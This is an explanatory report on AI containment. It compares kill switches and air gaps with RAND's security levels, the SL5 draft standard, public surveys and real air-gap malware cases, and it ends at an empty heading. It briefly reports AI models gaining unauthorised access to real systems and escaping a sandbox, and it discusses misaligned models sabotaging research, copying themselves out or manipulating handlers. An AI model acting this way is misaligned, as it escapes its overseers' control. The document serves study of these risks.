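# Air gaps, Faraday cages and kill switches: popular ideas about containing AI compared with what security engineers consider feasible

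## What has to be contained, and how do engineers grade the protection?

In AI safety and computer security, containment means keeping an AI system, or the files that make it up, within limits its operator sets. Popular ideas of containment are physical, such as unplugging the network cable, shielding the room and keeping an off switch within reach. Security engineers use versions of all these measures, but they first ask what might get out and who would be trying to get it out.

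"Containment" covers three problems. An outsider, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, may break in and steal the AI system. An insider, meaning a person with authorised access who misuses it or is exploited by someone else, may take the system. The system itself may also act outside the environment in which its operators meant it to stay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example of this third problem. During tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured.

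A measure that works for one of these problems can be useless for another. A kill switch is any way of stopping an AI system quickly, from halting a computing job to cutting the power. It may stop a model that is misbehaving on its owner's machines, but not a stolen copy running on someone else's. Even a perfect defence against theft would not stop a model from damaging outside systems, because it can do that without the file that makes it up ever leaving the building.

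### What a thief would take

Engineers have to contain the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A model with one trillion of these numbers (parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits.

Most public discussion of how to protect that file goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, published by the American non-profit research organisation RAND. The study concentrated on the weights because they hold the result of all the money spent on training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief would also need the architecture,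 the structure the numbers fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

A model's weights cannot be locked away while the model is in use, because the chips that run it must hold them in memory. This applies to training, answering users' questions, fine-tuning the model for a new purpose and studying its inner workings. RAND counted five settings that need protection: training, research, a company's internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises. Encryption protects the file in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips compute on decrypted numbers. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by shielding data inside the hardware while the chip works on it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the strategic next step, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Practice was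 sometimes much looser, with developers still keeping weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops as late as May 2025, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*.

The protection has to prevent theft, because a thief can copy the file at will and nobody can later show that every copy is gone. The owner may not even notice the theft, since the original stays in place. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cites news stories about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Thiergart adds that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer put in before release.

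### Barriers and leaks

Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data out of a protected system, and engineers use several kinds of barrier against it. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. People often confuse it with a sandbox, a restricted software environment for running a program. A sandbox may still be connected to other systems, so a model running in one is not necessarily offline. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, so a large file is slow to move out even though a connection exists.

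A Faraday cage is a conductive enclosure that blocks radio signals. TEMPEST is a set of government standards for limiting the signals that electronic equipment unintentionally emits.

Information can also leave a system through paths never meant for communication. If software already inside the system uses such a path to send data out, the path is called a covert channel. A side channel needs no sender inside, because somebody outside can get information by measuring the system's normal operation, such as its timing, power use or message sizes.

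### Against whom?

Engineers grade a system by specifying an attacker, with a budget and a length of time, and asking what would probably fail. They don't call it simply secure or insecure, because the same server room may be safe from an amateur indefinitely but from an intelligence agency for only a month.

RAND's study turned this habit into a scale. It sorts attackers by resources and skill into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, each able to do everything the one before it can. It also lists 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. These include unpatched software and weak passwords, but also bribery, extortion, job candidates planted by a rival, tampering by suppliers, armed break-ins and military takeover. Unplugging a network cable would stop none of these last six. A vector qualified if the study found evidence of its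 use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public.

RAND based its scores on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion), including government security specialists, security professionals from industry and 14 staff members of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then reviewed the draft scores, objected where they disagreed, and worked through some of the disagreements in workshops. Most of them commented on only a minority of the vectors. Each published score is a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average, and RAND rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible if documented cases contradicted it.

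A score is the rough likelihood that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only the most basic protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even without delivering them. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a well-defended AI company will lose its model. The scores were used to place each defence in the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the matching attack. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company planning for criminals could reasonably ignore them unless it also plans for states.

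Each of RAND's five security levels describes the protection that a system needs against the attacker with the same number.

| Level | Operations the system should withstand | Examples of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks of moderate effort or without a specific target | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups pursuing a low priority |
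| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

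RAND defines the highest level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND gives no percentage for either phrase. The number of independent security layers required rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strong protection in one place does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief can take a less protected copy of the weights if one exists.

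The grades for the lower levels deserve a good deal of trust, because the experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and argued only about details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about fundamentals. They also differed widely on side-channel attacks and on whether attackers have ready access to large stocks of software flaws that nobody else knows about. RAND suspected that its scores are too low, since many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the serious state operations they knew of had never become public.

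### Can anyone reach SL5?

RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." The study's summary adds that nobody could feasibly protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. RAND expected that companies would need help from the national security community. But RAND left out of its SL5 list any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. It was claiming that nobody had built such a system, not that nobody could build one.

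A year later, Nevo, the study's lead author, took the same position in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writing that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state's priority operations. The essay proposes building small pilot facilities first, then full-scale government-owned data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

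The most detailed attempt so far to say what SL5 would take comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025 with input from security staff at AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's preliminary draft, published as version 0.1 in March 2026. Two of its six authors, Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, co-lead the task force. The acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that being listed does not mean endorsement.

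The group's threat model follows RAND's top category. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of anything public, and the use of a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades. By 2028 or 2029, the group wants AI companies to be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. That date is close to RAND's guess of five years from 2024. It also explains why the draft first covers buildings, hardware and staff vetting, which take years to arrange.

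The draft covers more than RAND's study, which looked only at theft, copying or mimicry of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research secrets and prevent sabotage, because their main case is a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. They class a misaligned model, one that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this danger, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to it. So far, the people who write the standards have given less attention to a model acting on its own than to the other two containment problems.

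The draft acknowledges that it is unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, whether anyone can reliably detect hostile material in incoming data, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. With such major questions unanswered, the draft is a plan for reaching SL5 but not yet evidence that SL5 is achievable.

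RAND's interviewees ranged from people who thought the SL3 measures sufficient against every attacker to people who thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority state operation. Some security practitioners who take the pessimistic view argue that data in daily use has to be readable somewhere, and that the chips, software and staff that handle it are all possible ways in. The defender has to guard all of them for years against attackers who need only one and may have methods the defender has never heard of. They add that companies that learn what real isolation would cost tend to adopt something milder and call it equivalent.

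The pessimists' argument has a lot of merit. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. Public evidence cannot settle the matter, because a successful theft by a state may never come to light, and a defence that has held so far may not have faced a top-priority attempt. But strong protection is still useful, because even a capable state can run only a handful of operations on the scale of SL5, and a defence that forces an attacker to that scale keeps out nearly everyone else. Thiergart makes a similar point about models that try to escape. She thinks no design can contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but strong containment can give people time to find something better. The pessimists' argument does imply that a policy should not depend on weights staying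 secret from a determined state for ever, and even the SL5 standard does not promise that they will.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cited RAND's "currently not possible" to illustrate why a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. In May, an entry in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) recorded doubts that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices and planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". Most of that effort went into finding out how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and Anthropic did not focus on corresponding physical security. The prototype is therefore much better evidence of whether staff could work under such rules than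 of whether the rules would stop a state.

### Where the companies stand

AI companies do not publish audited ratings on RAND's scale, so the public figures are informal estimates and leaks. A 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI companies at SL2 to SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Thiergart thought the most advanced were perhaps starting on some SL4 measures and a few companies were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, called the frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and found some individual measures closer to SL4. One was Anthropic's egress limit, although the company enforced it in the network and SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

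The latest figure comes from a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 about security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays the same story but places both companies below that level. The difference matters because protection against criminal syndicates and insiders begins at SL3. Since most attackers are not states, either version is compatible with the goal in Anthropic's roadmap of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

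These estimates suggest an improvement of perhaps half a level in two years, but they are rough guesses, and a change that small is well within their error. The scale grades defences by the attackers they can stop, and attackers are improving. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026, and says AI is probably already speeding attackers up. A company that kept its 2024 defences unchanged would now rank lower on the scale than it did then. None of the estimates puts any company as a whole at SL4, the level meant to withstand routine operations by foreign intelligence services.

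## What do people outside computer security believe about containment?

Unlike RAND's experts, who began with the attacker, people outside computer security usually begin by imagining one dangerous computer in one room, with a plug that somebody can pull. This idea is at least 75 years old, and the writers who developed it seriously doubted it from the start.

### From Turing's power switch to the sealed box

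In his BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that it was not altogether unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains. If machines could think, he said, they might think better than people do. People might keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. Turing mentioned turning off the power only in passing and did not discuss whether it would work. A computer in 1951 was a single machine that filled a room, and its operators could cut the power by hand. In another lecture from about the same time, Turing said he expected machines to take control at some stage.

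About sixty years later, philosophers and computer scientists worked out the idea of a sealed machine in more detail. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it might persuade its handlers to help it. In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, published the same year, Roman Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligent system, though he suggested only that it might delay the harm.

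Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of confining an AI in a box to a much larger readership. It describes a computer with no network connection inside a Faraday cage, a metal mesh that stops it from transmitting radio signals. Bostrom treated this as one precaution among several. He warned that somebody has to read what the machine writes, and that a clever enough machine could manipulate that person. He also pointed out that tighter restrictions make the system less useful. Unlike RAND, which was worried about thieves getting in, these writers were mainly worried about a machine escaping.

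In 2016, Barack Obama discussed AI at the White House with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, for an issue of *WIRED* that Obama guest-edited, MIT News reported. "You just have to have somebody close to the power cord," Obama said, and laughed. A blog post that reproduces the remark, *President Obama in the current WIRED sounds like our patron saint* (2016), labels it as joking, so it is poor evidence of what Obama believed, though better evidence that he expected readers to already know the idea of unplugging an AI.

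Ten years later, popular commentators were mostly using the phrase to reject it. Kim Komando, who gives consumer technology advice on more than 510 US radio stations, argued against the idea in September in *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan* (2026). In the same week, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton doubted that a kill switch would keep working in the long run. Reynolds (2026), in *If A.I. starts to go off the rails*, describes a *New Yorker* cover on which a man in a lab coat pulls hard at a plug and cannot get it out.

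Headlines and cartoons show what editors expect readers to recognise, but not how many readers believe it. A few surveys bear on that question, but most of them measure something slightly different.

### Wanting an off switch

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely American voters surveyed agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. The AI Policy Institute, which polls the public about AI and campaigns on AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It used online panels that people choose to join, weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave a margin of error of ±4.2 points. Support was similar across parties, at 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, but lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 74%.

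A majority that large is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the wording probably helped, since it is easy to agree to a guarantee when no drawback is mentioned. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the questions in full, shows that respondents were given the off-switch statement straight after two others. One was that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and Congress should ensure that somebody addresses it, and the other was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. None of the three was presented with a drawback or an opposing argument. The institute did include opposing arguments when it asked about a formal safety review of advanced models, which 65% supported, and about government testing for national security risks, which 59% supported. These are different policies, so the gap in support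 may not be due to wording alone.

The institute acknowledges that it specified no mechanism for the off switch, so respondents also had to decide for themselves what one was. It lists several mechanisms that researchers discuss. Governments could control access to the specialised chips that AI needs, a developer could withdraw users' access to a model, or somebody could cut a data centre's power and network. Two voters who agreed with the statement may have had quite different mechanisms in mind, so a policymaker who cites the 86% as support for any one of them is claiming more than the poll shows.

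Wanting a switch also doesn't mean believing that anyone has built one. In the same poll, 84% agreed with the statement about losing control, so at least 70% of the sample must have agreed with both. Their demand for a switch seems to reflect worry more than confidence. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an earlier, nationally representative survey in 2023, 63% of US adults supported banning smarter-than-human AI. So many people probably wouldn't want a ban if they thought unplugging it would be enough.

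The kill switch has also become a campaign message. Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI risk in August and found one storyline that persuaded men and women of both ideologies. It moves from current harms such as lost jobs, through the case of an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, to future catastrophe, and then proposes a set of regulations, including a requirement that companies have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Because the switch was only one part of the package, the test didn't measure how much it persuaded people by itself. Later polls will partly measure how well such campaigns have worked.

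Another question in the AI Policy Institute's poll, closer to the protection of model weights, was whether companies that develop powerful models should have to adopt strong cybersecurity to keep foreign governments from obtaining the technology. This time respondents read arguments on both sides, and 70% were in favour and 14% against. Again, the question didn't specify what the companies would have to do.

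### Believing that a switch would be enough

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 AI experts, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements that Field had drawn from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, including "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." AI researchers had raised this idea often enough for it to make the list, so it is not confined to lay people.

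Of Field's respondents, 35% agreed with the statement. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29. The academics' average is close to neutral, but answers across the whole sample varied widely, which suggests division among the experts more than a lack of opinion.

The dramatic figure for safety researchers rests on very few people. Every average that Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so the group probably had about seven members. If so, five or six of them strongly disagreed with the statement. Most of the group came from Field's own fellowship programme in Cambridge. The survey's response rate was 10%, so the larger groups may not be typical of their professions either.

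Answers about the off switch also correlated with respondents' general views of AI. Experts who thought they could turn AIs off tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that other people overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field also asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, and those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Many respondents may therefore have been expressing their general feelings about AI without having thought much about how a shutdown would work.

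The 35% comes from Field's survey, which grouped respondents as academics, industry staff, safety researchers or "other", with no separate group for security engineers. It therefore doesn't show what people who know how to contain a computer system believe, since someone can be excellent at training neural networks and have no experience of isolating a data centre or dealing with an intruder. RAND interviewed security specialists, but about the theft of weights, not shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey on AI and national security in which respondents had little confidence in current or proposed measures to constrain AI systems, but such measures cover far more than kill switches and isolation.

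Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public a similar question in an experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited people in the United States through an online research platform between January and May 2026 and analysed 815 responses. After reading three short articles, participants said whether they agreed that, once AI systems are sufficiently advanced, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". Hou and colleagues published only a score that combined these answers with those to two other statements about losing control, so there is no percentage to compare with the 35% of Field's experts.

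The combined scores are still informative because they varied with what people had just read. Participants who read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale than those who read about recommendation systems, which companies use to suggest films or products. A smaller group that read warnings about AI catastrophes scored about 0.6 points higher than the recommendation readers. Before the reading, all the groups had scored almost the same on a different set of statements about control. The experiment mainly tested whether it matters if an article describes AI in human terms, and this made no meaningful difference to these scores. People's opinions on whether humans can keep control of AI seem to depend quite a lot on which AI they have in mind.

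Neither Field nor Hou and colleagues asked about air gaps or shielding. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 with a better sampling method than an opt-in panel, did not cover them either. Its questions were about regulation, local data centres and the effects of AI on daily life, and 69% of respondents expected AI to be bad for personal privacy and data security. Any estimate of how many people believe that a disconnected computer or a metal room is safe would therefore be a guess.

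### A wall and a burglar

Studies of ordinary computer security offer some help in guessing what people outside the field believe about containment. Rick Wash interviewed 33 home computer users for *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010) and described eight "folk models", informal pictures of a threat that people use to decide how to protect themselves. Four were about viruses and four about hackers. In one, the hacker is a burglar who breaks into computers to look for financial information. In another, hackers only go after "big fish", meaning rich or important targets.

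People who hold such models can reason sensibly from them. Somebody who believes that hackers only want big fish has little reason to protect an ordinary home computer, and will ignore expert advice to do so. The models fail when they leave out a threat. Wash's example was the botnet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack other people. The owner of a hijacked computer may lose nothing and notice nothing, so neither the burglar model nor the big fish model gives the owner a reason to act.

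Wash did not study AI, but his burglar model is easy to apply to it. In this picture, an air gap or a Faraday cage is a thick wall that stops a stranger from stealing a file or, if the machine itself is the danger, stops the machine from getting out. Neither version has an obvious place for an engineer who takes a bribe, a supplier who tampers with a part before delivery or a model that uses a connection its operators gave it. RAND lists 38 attack vectors largely because the outside intruder is only one case among many. Since the wall does stop that intruder, the folk picture is wrong only when people take it for the whole problem.

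Experts and lay people also choose different protections for themselves. In 2015 Iulia Ion, Rob Reeder and Sunny Consolvo published a comparison of the security habits of 231 experts and 294 non-experts. The non-experts relied on antivirus software, frequent password changes and visiting only websites they knew. The experts were more likely to install software updates, use a password manager and require a second proof of identity when logging in. One of the largest gaps was in updates, which 35% of the experts but only 2% of the non-experts named among their most important measures.

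Antivirus software is easy to picture as a guard at the door. An update is harder to picture because it repairs a flaw that the user has probably never heard of, and so is a second proof of identity, which is useful mainly when a thief already has the password. The experts planned for some of their defences to fail. A lay person may reasonably ask whether a barrier is strong enough, but an engineer will also want to know what happens after somebody gets past it.

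Computer scientists who spoke to the news agency AFP in September 2026 treated the kill switch in the same way. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto says that whoever deployed an AI agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. But if somebody used AI to spread a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from device to device, defenders would have to stop all the copies at once. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS calls the image of a single button misleading because no one person controls the many companies and services involved. Papernot also expects a shutdown to do more harm as hospitals, businesses and public offices come to depend on AI, since cutting off the computing power would stop their legitimate work too.

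The effect of containment on staff who need to use the computer every day is perhaps the hardest part for outsiders to see. People who imagine an unplugged computer seldom think of these staff, though their lost productivity was the main concern in Anthropic's prototype.

Lay people do consider the many routes a threat can take, and the need for early warning, when the threat is more familiar to them. In the interview where he joked about the power cord, Obama said that walls can't keep an airborne flu out of a country, so countries need public health systems that notice outbreaks early and respond fast.

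## Does disconnecting a computer from every network keep its contents safe?

An air gap blocks the remote attacks that most thieves rely on. A criminal who finds a flaw in a company's software can often exploit it over the internet from another continent, cheaply and with little risk of arrest, and can try again the next day. If the computer has no network connection, the criminal can't reach it remotely, and a stolen password is useless unless the thief can get to the keyboard.

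People can still reach a computer that is disconnected from every network. Staff use it, suppliers deliver its parts, engineers repair it, and somebody has to bring in the files it works on. Any of these people can carry something harmful in or something valuable out, sometimes without knowing it.

### Why people keep crossing the gap

A computer that nothing entered or left would be very safe but almost useless. Operators of a disconnected computer still have to load new data, install software and take the results to whoever needs them. When a disk fails, somebody has to bring in a new one and decide what to do with the old one, which may still hold secrets.

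A connected computer can download security updates by itself within hours, but staff have to carry them to an isolated one, so they tend to arrive late and known flaws stay unfixed for longer. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at the Slovak security company ESET (2021), said that air gapping "is not a silver bullet" and doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' bad habits.

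Armed forces have used isolated networks for decades and have the same problem. Japan's army keeps classified information on a closed network and brings in outside data on USB sticks when necessary, according to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026). The Register's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026) describes Air Force staff who carried data between networks on CDs, and pilots who planned missions in Afghanistan with infected drives.

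Many systems that people call air-gapped have a connection somewhere. A manager wants production figures on an office computer, or a manufacturer wants to monitor its machine remotely, so somebody adds a cable and leaves it there. In 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, told a congressional subcommittee about hundreds of security assessments at private companies. The assessors had never found an industrial control network that was separate from the company's ordinary network, and on average they found 11 direct connections between the two. Not all of those companies had claimed to have an air gap, but the findings suggest that owners shouldn't assume they have one unless they have checked recently. The same applies to AI sandboxes, some of which turned out in 2026 to have internet access.

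### What has got across

In 2008, malware (malicious software) called agent.btz got into both classified and unclassified networks at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that the infection began when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the region. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces it to a trip to a nearby stall to buy flash drives and says the Pentagon's ordeal lasted 14 months. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency and wrote that the code was in a position to send data abroad, but he did not say that it had done so. The US military banned removable drives in November 2008 and relaxed the ban in early 2010.

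Stuxnet, sabotage malware that came to light in 2010, made uranium-enrichment centrifuges malfunction at an Iranian nuclear site. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, later estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of them. According to the Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*, investigators found evidence that somebody had physically planted the malware on the equipment. Stuxnet only had to get in to do its damage. Stealing data is harder because the attacker must also get the data out, so Stuxnet is better evidence that an air gap can fail against sabotage than against theft.

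GoldenJackal is a group that spies on governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports that it targeted isolated computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus, where researchers found its tools in 2019 and again in 2021. It also repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, the attackers again got in through a USB drive that staff used on both connected and isolated machines. ESET inferred from the tools that the group was very likely after confidential files, so the campaigns are stronger evidence of a long and serious effort than of any particular loss. Documents are also much smaller than a leading AI model, and none of these cases shows anyone stealing a file that large.

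### ESET's count of 17

Three famous cases may not be representative. ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to attack air-gapped networks, produced over about 15 years. All of them attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. All were built for spying, and at least one was also built for sabotage. Most allowed the attacker to stay far away, but a few seem to have needed an accomplice on site. ESET found no confirmed attack in which malware sent data across a gap by radio, sound or another covert signal.

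The striking result of 17 out of 17 follows partly from what ESET chose to count. Its definition covered only malware that communicates across the gap, which excludes cases such as an engineer walking out with a disk full of files or a supplier tampering with a part. ESET also knew three of the 17 only from leaked documents and had never examined the software itself.

The list is almost certainly incomplete as well. Security companies discover a lot of malware through reports that customers' computers send automatically. An isolated computer sends none, so disconnecting it removes one way an intruder might be noticed. Several of the 17 had been active for years before anyone described them publicly.

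ESET drew fairly basic advice from this. Organisations should remove or disable USB ports where they can, clean every drive before plugging it into an isolated machine, stop programs from running directly off a drive, and inspect isolated machines regularly. The company wanted defenders to do these things before worrying about exotic techniques that had only worked in laboratories.

ESET concluded that well-resourced groups of the kind states usually sponsor were behind all 17 tools, although experts disagree about which group made agent.btz. As of 2024, ESET still knew of no one else who had developed such tools, and its explanation was that an air-gapped network takes far more resources to break into than a connected one. In RAND's terms, an air gap probably stops most remote attacks by anyone below the level of a state, possibly more than any other single measure does.

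### An unscanned drive in Japan

The best-documented recent case may not have involved a spy. In February 2025 a soldier in Itami, near Osaka, reported that a computer was running slowly, and a scan found malware that had come from a USB drive. The newspaper Nikkei obtained internal army documents about the incident, and Newsweek summarised Nikkei's story in June 2026. Six of eight drives that the army had received during earthquake relief work carried the malware. Staff had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements. According to the security company Bitdefender, investigators matched the malware to a strain that a US security firm had linked to a Chinese hacking group.

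The army's own findings, published on 15 September 2026, were less dramatic. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reports that a member of the force brought the drive in against the rules, and that the regional headquarters then registered it as official equipment. Investigators could not find out where it came from. The defence ministry described the malware as an old type that only copies itself. It found no leak and no spread to other systems, and has not confirmed any link to China.

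It remains unclear whether this was an attack. Even by the ministry's account, an infected drive was in use for about ten months in an environment that included systems cut off from the internet. The rules required a virus check every time anyone used a drive, but staff had not carried out the checks. Malware designed to steal data might have had the same ten months to operate.

Infected drives are also common enough to matter. After the news broke, Mie Prefecture checked more than 10,000 USB drives that its offices use for work and found malware on 47 of them, according to *三重県、庁内のUSBメモリ47個からマルウェア検知 陸自の報道受け1万個超を一斉調査* (林, 2026). That is fewer than one in 200, and all of the malware was old and inactive, but a large organisation can easily have several hundred drives in use. *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026) reported that the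 national government was preparing a survey of USB use by local governments across the country.

States are still developing tools to reach isolated computers. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign that it attributes with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes new tools for moving commands and data between connected and isolated computers, again on removable media. It names no organisation whose isolated network the group entered, so the campaign is evidence of intent and ability more than of success.

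Most of the work of maintaining an air gap therefore comes after the one-time setup that some people picture. Every day, staff have to check each drive and refuse any new cable, however convenient. The Japanese case shows how long a lapse can last when nobody is looking for it.

### An isolated network for AI

An AI company would have to isolate much more than one computer. In their draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues propose a network that has no connection to any outside network and contains smaller, stricter zones. Staff would use this SL5 Network to develop and train models and to run them for internal purposes. The stricter zones, called weight enclaves, would contain all the machines that work directly with the most sensitive weights, and each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility.

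Only tested and cryptographically signed software may run in the enclaves that hold the weights. Researchers are not allowed to try out code there as they write it, which is how a lot of AI research is normally done. AI models that write and run their own experiments do so outside the enclaves, in confined environments with limited privileges, so a harmful program produced by an experiment would not be running on the machines that hold the weights.

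Thiergart and colleagues use "air-gapped" rather loosely. Their SL5 Network can include several data centres and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links that each have two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. This private network has no connection to the internet, but a state might still attack the cables that run between cities. The draft also describes the enclaves as air-gapped, though they accept new code and answer requests from the rest of the SL5 Network across a controlled boundary, with a physical limit on how fast data can flow out. The design seems sensible, because nobody could work with a model that was completely sealed off.

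Everything from outside first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. This includes training data, code, images, audio and even the prompts people send to a model. Automated tools then check it for adversarial content, which is material designed to corrupt or manipulate an AI model. Anything they flag stays in quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample, and the rest may go in.

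Nobody yet knows how to do this screening reliably, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, and that may be the most serious weakness of an air gap for AI. A traditional isolated computer might need a few files a week, which a careful person could inspect one by one, but a model in training takes in more text than any staff could read. The draft asks companies to record which version of a detector checked which data so that they can scan it again when the tools improve, but a model may already have trained on the data by then.

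Transfers too large for the cap on outgoing data have to leave an enclave on encrypted physical media, so anyone who steals a drive on the way should be unable to read it. The risk from portable media that ESET's count showed is lower here, because a drive that travels only between two enclaves never goes near an ordinary office computer, where it might pick up malware. This protection depends on staff making no exceptions, and the Japanese army's strict rule did not prevent them.

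### What isolation costs

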